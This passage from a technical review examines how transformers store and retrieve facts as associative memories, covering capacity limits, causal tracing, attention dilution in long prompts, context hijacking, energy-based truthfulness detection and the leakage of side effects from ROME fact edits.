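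With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, for example, the crosstalk is about three times as long as the correct value. The correct token still scores about 1, while the highest-scoring wrong token scores around 0.4. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that the readout can be correct for every pair as long as $N$ is below $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so the number of pairs it can store grows nearly in proportion to its size. The 1982 network also has about $d^2$ connections but holds only about $0.14d$ patterns, because it has to restore all $d$ units of each pattern.

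The $d^2$ result requires every key to have a different answer. If many keys share answers, as people born in the same city do, the capacity of the linear memory may fall to about $d$.

A second limitation, which matters more for facts, is that a linear memory given a mixed cue returns a mixture of outputs. It therefore cannot give the combination of "Poland" and "capital" its own output. Bietti and colleagues note that doing so requires a nonlinear memory, such as an MLP layer.

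### How many facts fit, and in which part

Nichani and colleagues designed a task that requires such combinations. Each prompt contains one subject, such as "France", and one relation, such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. The model has to find both and output the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations there are $SR$ facts, and no two relations share an answer. Each token has a fixed random vector.

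They construct two one-layer transformers that answer every prompt correctly. In both, the QK matrices make the heads attend to the subject and the relation and ignore the other tokens, but the facts are in different places:

- In the attention-only model, the OV matrices are linear associative memories. "France" adds a little of every answer about France, such as its capital and its president. "Capital" adds a little of every capital. Only "Paris" receives both contributions, so it scores highest.
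- In the model with an MLP layer, the heads simply copy the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP layer maps their sum to "Paris".

The MLP construction uses the idea behind dense associative memory, but without tied weights or an energy. In Nichani and colleagues' basic MLP memory, the output is approximately

$$\sum_{i} (k_i\cdot x)^p\, v_i$$

where the power $p$ depends on how wide the layer is. Because the power shrinks the crosstalk, an MLP layer with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. For the layers that Geva and colleagues studied, with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 dimensions, $md$ is about 4 million, compared with 4,096 if each neuron held one memory.

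Both transformers come close to the theoretical limit. Nichani and colleagues prove that any model needs at least about $\log D$ bits per fact, where $D$ is the number of possible answers to each relation. They also trained small transformers of many shapes. The maximum number of facts each could learn with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. For a set of 1,024 facts, attention parameters could make up for missing MLP parameters and vice versa, provided the attention layer was large enough to pick out the subject and relation.

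This result makes the theory less useful for finding where a model stores facts. If attention and MLP layers can store the same facts about equally efficiently, capacity gives no reason to look in one rather than the other.

Capacity does say something about which facts a model will lack. When some facts appear much more often than others, the best use of limited memory is to store the most frequent ones. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates a result by Cabannes and colleagues for linear memories in which frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The error is approximately

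$$T^{-(1-1/\alpha)} + d^{-c}$$

where $T$ is the number of training examples and $c$ depends on how strongly the matrix stores common and rare pairs. More data reduces only the first term, so a model that is too small keeps making mistakes however long it trains.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies another division of labour, between attention and an MLP layer. To complete "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a model must infer the relation from the examples and then look up the answer. In the paper's one-layer transformer, a fixed MLP layer stores the facts, and attention learns to combine the examples so that the MLP layer can identify the relation. As few as eight training sequences were often enough for attention to learn this. The researchers put the facts in the MLP layer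 themselves, so the experiment shows how attention can use such a store but not that trained models have one.

### Facts in the embeddings

The results so far assume random, fixed token vectors, but real models learn their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that learned embeddings can be a third place to store facts. In its construction, a subject's embedding has one block for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. The embedding for "France" would already contain codes for "Paris", "French" and other answers. The MLP layer only selects the block that matches the relation in the prompt. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the embedding needs about $6R\log N$ dimensions, and the MLP layer can be similarly small.

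This saves little storage overall because it moves the facts into the embedding table. In one experiment, a model with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations learned all 65,536 facts with 128-dimensional embeddings. The subject embeddings alone contain 524,288 numbers, or eight per fact. With the embeddings frozen at random values, the model needed 512 dimensions.

In the most direct test of the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, replaced all the facts with made-up ones, and rewrote only the subject embeddings to encode them. The unchanged MLP layer retrieved a substantial share of the new facts, which it could not have done if it had been a lookup table for the old ones.

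The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer's output vector from the model's internal state at the last token of the subject. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the probes ranked the correct token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the models use it. The probes worked better in the middle and later layers than on the input embeddings. A name like "Space Needle" has several tokens and no single embedding, so some layer has to assemble its facts. For such names, the small selector could still describe later layers correctly, but the facts would have to come from the weights of earlier layers.

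### What training can find

Nichani and colleagues' capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, ask how much data a model needs to find them. Their task is simpler: one marked token in a sequence determines the label, and the model has to learn which label belongs to which token. They analyse three gradient steps with random embeddings. For a model with an MLP layer, one of their conditions for success is

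$$n\, d\, \sqrt{m} \;\gtrsim\; V L^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $V$ the number of different tokens and $L$ the length of each sequence. At a fixed model size, doubling the length therefore quadruples the number of examples this condition demands. With short sequences, a model can reach the best possible capacity with about as many examples as it takes to see every token. With long ones, it needs either more data or more parameters than that. A count of parameters may thus overestimate how many facts a model has actually learned from long texts.

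The training algorithm also affects how a model learns facts. In a simplified version of their task, Nichani and colleagues found that a model learns relations before subjects when there are many more subjects. For a while, when asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of a random country. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that this delay depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, ordinary gradient descent takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subjects as the relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio was about 2. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives every direction of an update the same strength, reduced it to about 1.

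Li and colleagues also studied an idealised version of Adam, another common optimiser. Depending on the embeddings, the model learned relations first, subjects first, or both at the same rate. So associative memory alone does not determine the order in which a model learns facts. All these results concern continuous-time versions of the optimisers, attention without a softmax, and perpendicular embeddings. They address when a model learns a fact rather than where it stores it.

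### Looking for facts in pretrained models

Causal tracing searches for facts by damaging a prompt and repairing one internal state at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

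1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the activations.
2. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. The third run keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

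Meng and colleagues then restored a state while keeping the MLP layers at that token in their damaged condition. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those in higher layers still had most of its effect. Holding the attention layers fixed made no similar difference. The answer evidently depends on how the middle MLP layers process the subject. The researchers proposed that each of these layers retrieves properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They modelled the MLP output matrix as a linear associative memory and tested this by rewriting individual facts.

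Causal tracing measures activations, so it shows where information passes through the model, not which weights store it. An MLP layer would show a strong effect even if it only selected an answer that the subject's vector already contained, as in the model of Ravfogel and colleagues. Tracing also has limited resolution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which questions whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit, notes that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in one of its examples.

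*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and found a similar pattern. It also found a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The paper suggests that these layers combine the parts of a name, and a further test indicated that they contribute little to recalling the fact.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information flows from the subject to the answer by blocking attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Each model was tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. The last token received information about the relation first, then information about the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up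 to 60%.

Before that point, the model had collected many facts about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the state at the last token of "Iron Man" promoted words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Disabling early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while disabling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This fits the idea that MLP layers look up facts and attention moves them.

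But attention helped select the answer as well as move it. In 68% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the correct answer as its top word, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When attention extracted the answer from the subject's state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that state, so the heads must have picked it out from many alternatives. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV matrix itself linked the subject to the answer. These figures suggest that some facts are stored partly in attention weights, although they depend on translating internal vectors into words, which is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

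The balance between MLP layers and attention also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are key to recall in GPT-type models, but finds that recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention. A survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), *The AI Hippocampus*, still presents storage in MLP layers and in attention as rival hypotheses. Nichani and colleagues' constructions allow storage in either, so both hypotheses could be right, for different models or for different facts in one model.

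### What the theory predicted

The modern Hopfield identity predicted none of these findings. The two models of weight memory did better, but mainly in small transformers that researchers trained to test them.

| Finding | Relation to the theory | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons respond to recognisable text patterns | predicted | one 16-layer model |
| Attention and MLP parameters can replace each other | predicted | one-layer models |
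| With learned embeddings, the required dimension grows with $\log N$ | predicted | one-layer models |
| The number of facts grows in proportion to parameters | measured first, explained later | transformers trained on synthetic facts |
| Middle MLP layers matter at the last subject token | measured first | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J |
| Attention heads link subjects to answers | measured first, shown to be possible later | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J |
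| Recall relies more on attention in Qwen-type models | measured; the theory allows either | Qwen-type models |
| A linear map can read answers from the subject's state | partly predicted | five pretrained models |

Even the predictions in the first three rows come from the same papers as the experiments that confirmed them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the proportional growth in the fourth row before Nichani and colleagues explained it. For the last row, earlier work had found that models encode many relations linearly, and Ravfogel and colleagues added the prediction that the subject's state points directly to the output vector of the answer.

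A more demanding test would examine the errors of models too small to store all their facts. Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned that if embeddings contain several answers at once, an overloaded model should often answer the wrong question about the right subject, such as giving a person's occupation instead of their birthplace. Such errors made up 78–84% of all errors in their small models. At a similar accuracy of about 57%, they made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings but only 39% with frozen ones. The kinds of errors a pretrained model makes could therefore help show whether it keeps its facts in the subject's representation or in a lookup table, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave that test to future work.

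## Does the comparison explain why retrieval fails?

The comparison explains several ways a model can fail to retrieve something from its prompt. An attention head can miss the right key because another key resembles it, because the head's query is inaccurate, or because attention is spread across thousands of other keys. Experiments on long prompts suggest that distractors similar to the target hurt retrieval more than length alone. The comparison explains much less about failures to recall facts learned in training. An attempt to detect false answers from the Hopfield energy produced only a weak signal.

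### Three ways to miss a key

Let $k_1$ be the key that a head should find and $k_2$ a competitor. The right key's logit advantage is the difference between the two scores that enter the softmax:

$$a = \beta\,(q\cdot k_1 - q\cdot k_2)$$

With only these two keys, the right one gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-a})$.

If the keys are nearly identical, as in the example of the two Adas, $a$ is close to zero and the head blends the two values about equally.

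If the query is inaccurate, $a$ can be negative. For keys of equal length, the scores tie when the query is halfway between the keys, and the wrong key scores higher once the query is closer to it. In Hopfield terms, the query has started in the wrong basin. Raising $\beta$ then puts even more weight on the wrong key.

A head can also fail without any close competitor. Suppose the right key leads each of the other $N-1$ keys by the same advantage. Its weight is then

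$$w = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-a}}$$

| Number of keys | Weight at $a = 8$ | Weight at $a = 12$ | Weight at $a = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 62% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 90% |

The right key keeps half of the attention weight if its score exceeds every other key's score by $\ln(N-1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 keys and 11.5 for 100,000. The error bound for one-step retrieval contains the same trade-off between the number of patterns and an exponential of their separation.

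### Dilution in long prompts

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of items, $N$, grows. A finite vocabulary keeps a transformer's scores within such a range, so dilution is unavoidable in the limit.

How soon this matters depends on how wide the range of scores is. When Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B read a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 and 5.8, respectively. A gap of 5.7 lets a head put at most 7% of its weight on one of 4,000 tokens. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, and a gap of 14.8 would allow up to 72% on one of a million tokens. A typical head therefore can't single out one token in a long text, but a few heads might.

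The scores of the wrong keys, or distractors, also vary. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat them as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of these scores rises as distractors accumulate, so the right key has to score about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average distractor to stay ahead. Getting half of the weight is harder. For moderate $\sigma$, the exponentials of the distractors' scores add up to about $N e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the right key needs a lead of

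$$\ln N + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

over the average. This is never less than the first threshold. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 distractors, the two thresholds are 4.8 and 12. A key with a lead of 8 would almost certainly rank first, yet it would receive less than 2% of the weight. A head can therefore find the right key and still write mostly the values of other keys.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a whole document collection in its prompt and name the document that answers a question. On web-search questions, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In layer 19, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total output shrank by only about a third. At 5,000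 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model named it for only 19%.

Dilution could explain this fall, but so could the harder competitors in the larger collections. For each question, the full collection included 24 passages chosen because they resembled a good answer. The 500-document version had, on average, one such passage for every four questions. The accuracy of a conventional retriever, which picks the best-matching document without a softmax over the collection, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. When Gollapudi and colleagues restricted their model's later layers to the 256 best-scoring documents, its accuracy on the full collection rose from 0.2% to 18.8%. Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to $\ln N$, which amounts to raising $\beta$ as the collection grows, produced most of the same improvement.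 As a rough estimate, then, similar documents account for the fall from about 95% to 20%, and dilution for most of the rest. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, close to the conventional retriever's result, so dilution may have affected it relatively little.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) separated the effects of prompt length and competing statements more cleanly, using five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when statements in the same format replaced the filler in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. Tests with shorter prompts showed that most of the loss of accuracy came from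 statements that gave the river a different code.

In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, attention on the right statement explained 35–58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2–8%. Liu did not intervene on the attention, so this is a correlation. The loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed near zero until attention on the statement fell to about 35%. For a single key to receive 35% of the attention among 32,000 other keys, its score would need to be about 9.8 higher than theirs, so the model's retrieval heads may achieve close to that advantage against unrelated text.

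Liu's data can also be used to check the blending prediction. If $n$ rival statements have the same key as the right one, all $n+1$ should get equal weight, and the right code's probability should fall by a factor of $n+1$. Its natural log probability should therefore drop by 0.69 with one rival and 1.10 with two. Liu measured drops of 1.37 and 2.24, about twice as much. Later layers may amplify the competition, or the model may put most of its probability on one code in each prompt, which would also increase the average drop.

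These errors may not be retrieval failures. A prompt that gives two codes for the river contains nothing to show which is right. Prompts of 32,000 tokens had about 50 rival codes on average, so a random choice would be right only 2% of the time.

Tests in which nothing else resembles the target support the view that length alone is a modest problem. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compared several 3-billion-parameter designs on finding an out-of-place string in up to 128,000 tokens. Full softmax attention did far better than the alternatives, which the paper attributes to full attention's nearly lossless recall. Where dilution does matter, sparsemax and related functions can avoid it, because *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the lead in score the target needs under these functions does not grow with $N$.

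### Does attention inherit the classical capacity limit?

*Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) argues that attention inherits the limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit because it is equivalent to a Hopfield update. But that limit applies to the 1982 Hopfield network, and attention is equivalent to the update of the modern one, which has a far larger capacity. The paper's small-scale tests of attention also showed no such limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini each retrieved all 20 facts from a prompt.

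The collapse occurred in a linear associative memory that stored facts as sentence embeddings. When the average cosine similarity between the embeddings (their semantic density) was about 0.7, accuracy was 40% with five facts and 1.3% with 75. Overlapping keys produce crosstalk in such a memory, whereas attention keeps each key separate.

Zahn and colleagues also tested a modern Hopfield network on facts from Wikipedia. At $\beta = 8$, it retrieved 97% of 100 facts, 10.5% of 1,000 and 0.5% of the full set of 16,309. A plain search for the nearest stored embedding retrieved 45.7% of the full set. The paper attributes the gap to the network storing its patterns in shared parameters, but a modern Hopfield network stores each pattern separately, as the search does.

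The dilution calculation explains the failure better. For embeddings of length 1, $\beta = 8$ gives a fact that exactly matches the cue a score only about 8 higher than an unrelated fact's before the softmax, which is too little when there are thousands of facts. As $\beta$ grows, the softmax picks out the most similar pattern, so the network becomes the same nearest-embedding search that scored 45.7%. The experiment tried no value above 8. It shows that $\beta$ was too low for so many facts, but doesn't establish a limit on attention.

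Similar keys still cause errors, even in the nearest-embedding search. Zahn and colleagues stored sentences such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210", where facts about the same kind of measurement had a density of 0.96. The search was right every time with 10 facts but only 28% of the time with 10,000. Changing $\beta$ can't fix these errors, because a wrong key matches the query better than the right one does.

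Attention heads may not face the same problem, even if sentence embeddings are densely packed. Any component that all the keys share adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the softmax's output. A head's QK matrix can also select the part that differs, such as the wine's number. To predict interference in a trained model, researchers would need to measure the separation between the head's own keys, relative to the errors in its queries.

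### When a prompt displaces a known fact

A prompt can also disrupt recall of facts stored in a model's weights. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but if the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first, it answers "Chicago". *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* calls this context hijacking. Gemma-2B made the same mistake, and Llama-2-7B made it after eight copies of the sentence.

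The researchers repeated the test on CounterFact, a dataset of about 22,000 facts that pairs each true answer with a false one. If the false answer was Guam, they put "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt and checked whether the model gave Guam a higher probability than the true answer. This happened much more often with the instruction than without it, and each repetition, up to five, increased the effect. A related word could also make the false answer more likely, as "France" did for "French", so copying words from the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

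The paper proposes a simplified task, called latent concept association, to explain hijacking. Each token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the tokens in a prompt tend to share most of their concepts with the answer. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by averaging all the tokens equally and using its value matrix to count, for each possible answer, the tokens that differ from it in exactly one concept.

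With three concepts, for instance, 001, 010 and 100 are clues for the answer 000, while 110, 101 and 011 are clues for 111. A prompt with three clues for 000 and two for 111 produces 000. Adding two more clues for 111 changes the answer to 111. A clue counts whether a sentence affirms or denies it, so "not in Chicago" can still count towards Chicago.

This account relies on a linear associative memory in the value matrix. It doesn't use the Hopfield identity, since the query and key matrices can be zero. It also has no basins, and each clue just adds to a score. Hijacking rises gradually, which fits this account, but an average over thousands of facts would look gradual even if each answer flipped abruptly.

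A second explanation is contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a form of this in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence introduces "Tokyo" as a distractor. In about three quarters of their test prompts, the model preferred the right answer when the first sentence was absent, and adding that sentence measurably weakened the preference. In those cases, the right answer's lead over the distractor shrank by 3.9 logits on average. Disabling 80 attention heads made the lead larger than it had been without the first sentence.

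A plausible explanation under the context-memory theory is that the head's query matches "the capital of" but not the country, and this poor cue leads it to retrieve Tokyo. Zheng and Shi found that many of the responsible heads are the same across relations, which fits a general copying mechanism better than damage to individual facts.

Larger models resist some of these effects. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the false answer's logit by 9.7 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, but the boost from a random word grew from 0.8 to 2.0. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families and found that whole sentences also become more likely after they appear in a prompt, and that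 this effect weakens as models grow.

Evidence on "do not think of" instructions is mixed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept remains recoverable from a model's internal states after an instruction to suppress it, though less so than after a plain mention. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that forbidden concepts became more accessible right after the instruction, but that repetition helped suppress them, whereas in the original hijacking result repetition made the failure worse.

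The closest test of recent large models uses false rules instead of true sentences. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 3,500 prompts with worked examples that follow a pseudoscientific rule, then asked for the real-world answer. Among responses that matched either the true answer or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 55% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, and the other four models 37–45%. A prompt can therefore still override what recent models learned in training. But worked examples can look like instructions, so the result doesn't show that "not in Chicago" would still lead these models to the wrong answer.

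### Can the energy reveal a false answer?

If recall is descent in an energy landscape, true answers might have lower energy than false ones. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested this on 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a true and a false answer to each question and computed a Hopfield-style energy from the attention scores.

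True answers had lower energy than false ones on average, with a paired effect size of −0.27. If the differences are normally distributed, the true answer has the lower energy in about 61% of pairs. A classifier trained on 15 energy features ranked a random true answer above a random false one 66% of the time (an AUC of 0.66), compared with 50% for guessing.

Differences in the answers' length, overlap with the question, or token frequency could produce a difference this small. The energy is minus the logarithm of a sum over keys, so it falls as the text gets longer. If all scores are equal and the question has 20 tokens, the average energy over a 20-token answer is lower than over a 10-token answer by about $0.17/\beta$, regardless of content. An answer that repeats words from the question may also match more keys, which would lower its energy. Common and rare tokens may have queries and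 keys with different norms, which would change the energy too. A convincing test would match the answers on all three properties.

The energy can also change when the head's output doesn't, because adding the same number to every score changes the energy but leaves every attention weight the same. The paper's second measure, the retrieval margin, should avoid this problem if it is a difference between scores, but it separated the answers about as weakly, with an effect size of 0.24. The energy difference appeared mainly in layers 0 to 8. The paper interprets this as early pattern matching, but early layers also respond strongly to wording, so the difference may partly reflect how the answers were phrased. The benchmark is also a concern, because if a model has learned a misconception well, the theory gives no reason to expect the false answer to have a high energy.

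Simpler measures based on entropy set a higher standard. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention with

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

and average the result over heads and tokens. This is the sum of the derivatives $p_i(1-p_i)$ that limit a focused head's training signal. The researchers argue that training has already settled the heads where the sum is low, so a high value suggests that an answer rests on associations the model has not learned well. Without any training, the measure predicted whether a model's own answers were correct with an average AUC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. The entropy of the output tokens reached 0.646.

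These scores and the energy classifier's 0.66 come from different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Ostmeier and colleagues judged answers the models had generated, while the energy study used answers written in advance. To show that the energy adds information, researchers would need to compare it with attention entropy, output probability and answer length on the same answers.

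### Failures outside the theory

Some failures involve no retrieval error. If the training text repeatedly gives the wrong birthplace for a person, the model may store and retrieve that birthplace accurately. The answer is then false even though the associative memory worked as intended. If training never stored the fact, a linear memory still returns some vector for the unfamiliar cue, and the retrieval formula does not indicate that the vector is a guess.

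The theory also doesn't predict whether a model will follow the prompt or its weights when they disagree. An ordinary transformer has no shared energy function for comparing "London" in the prompt with "Warsaw" in the weights. To judge which of two contradictory statements to believe, a model needs evidence beyond similarity, such as the source or date of each statement.

Position can also cause failures, even without competing keys. Liu hid neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention but kept the remaining tokens at their original positions. The hidden tokens could not receive any attention weight, so the dilution formula predicts no loss. Yet accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points, while the same filler did no harm when visible. Liu attributes the loss to long gaps between positions, which did not occur in training.

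## Does the comparison predict the side effects of editing a fact?

The comparison predicts one kind of side effect. If an MLP layer's output matrix is a linear associative memory, then rewriting one fact also changes what the matrix returns for every key that overlaps with the edited fact's key, by an amount that can be calculated in advance. This helps explain why models degrade as edits accumulate, although some break much sooner than a simple estimate suggests. The formula can't identify which other facts should change as a logical consequence of the edit. This analysis comes from the linear memory model, not from the identity between Hopfield retrieval and attention.

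### The edit as a least-squares problem

Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single MLP output matrix $W$. Suppose that $W$ maps the stored keys $K$ to the values $V$ with the smallest possible squared error. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, ROME solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

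Because $W$ already minimises the error, any change $D = \hat W - W$ adds exactly $\lVert DK\rVert^2$ to it. The problem is therefore to get the new pair in while disturbing the old readouts as little as possible in total. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $DC = \Lambda k_*^T$, where $C = KK^T$ records which directions the keys use. Solving for $D$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint gives

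$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is a single outer product. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text.

The formula still needs a key and a value. For the key, Meng and colleagues average the MLP activations at the last token of the subject over 50 short random prefixes. For the value, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes a prompt such as "Space Needle is a". The memory model thus determines how ROME writes the pair, but the value comes from a search that runs through all the later layers.

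Single edits work well. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for nearly all the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. For nearby subjects whose correct answer is the old one, the old answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer instead of using ROME reduced this figure to 40.4%.

### How much an edit leaks

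For any other key $k_j$, the formula gives

$$\hat W k_j - W k_j = p_j\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p_j = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

So the output for every other key changes by the same vector as the output for the edited key, scaled by the other key's leak $p_j$. If $C$ is the identity and the keys have length 1, the leak is the cosine between the two keys. Suppose the keys for Poland and Portugal have a cosine of 0.3, and an edit changes Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For Portugal, the matrix then returns the vector for Lisbon plus 30% of the difference between the vectors for Kraków and Warsaw. Lisbon still scores highest, so this one edit would probably not change the answer.

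In practice $C$ is not the identity, and it affects how much of an edit leaks to each key. For example, suppose nine of a memory's ten keys point almost exactly along $(1,0)$, the tenth points along $(0,1)$, and we edit the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. An update that ignored $C$ would leak 80% to each of the nine and 60% to the tenth. ROME's update leaks only 21% to each of the nine but 139% to the tenth, whose readout changes by more than that of the edited key. The total squared leak falls from 6.1 to 2.3, but most of what remains goes to the isolated key. By this reasoning, facts with unusual keys are the most exposed to side effects from other edits.

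The average leak doesn't depend on how the keys are arranged. Let $\Sigma$ be $C$ divided by the number of keys. The squared leak, averaged over those keys, is exactly $1/(k_*^T\Sigma^{-1}k_*)$, and the denominator averages $d$, the dimension of the keys. A typical edit therefore leaks about $1/\sqrt d$ to a typical key, as it would if the keys were random.

If many edits make changes of similar length in unrelated directions, their leaks add up like the steps of a random walk. After $N$ edits, the accumulated leak at a typical key is about

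$$\sqrt{N/d}$$

of one edit, and it reaches a whole edit at $N = d$. Here $d$ is the number of neurons in the MLP layer, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. The accumulated leak would be about 8% after 100 edits and 35% after 2,000.

In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) confirmed the same square-root law in an artificial linear memory with 1,024 dimensions, which adds plain outer products without ROME's correction by $C^{-1}$. With random keys, the mean squared crosstalk was 0.25 for 256 stored pairs, 1.00 for 1,024 and 4.00 for 4,096. When the keys were correlated in the way expected for related facts, it rose to 4.20 for 1,024 pairs, which makes a typical error about twice as long as a stored value. Even with 4,096 correlated pairs, though, the right value was the closest match for 99.5% of keys.

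### The test in *Knowledge in Superposition*

In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues derived the leak for repeated edits and measured it in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They computed $p$ in every layer for every pair among 128 facts that all the models had learned.

Most of the leaks were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some large ones. The leaks were more concentrated around zero in larger models and less concentrated in later layers. The researchers conclude that models tend to store facts in perpendicular directions but lack the space to do so fully. The concentration around zero is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the correction by $C^{-1}$ makes the average squared leak small for any set of keys.

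The largest leaks in the first layer of GPT-J were 1.00, between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The next-highest value on the list was 0.13, between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Hu and colleagues attribute the high values to related content, but a more likely explanation is that the names end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so the input to its first MLP layer depends only on the current token and is identical for two names with the same final token. These cases are therefore weak evidence about edits in the middle layers, where the model has already combined the parts of a name.

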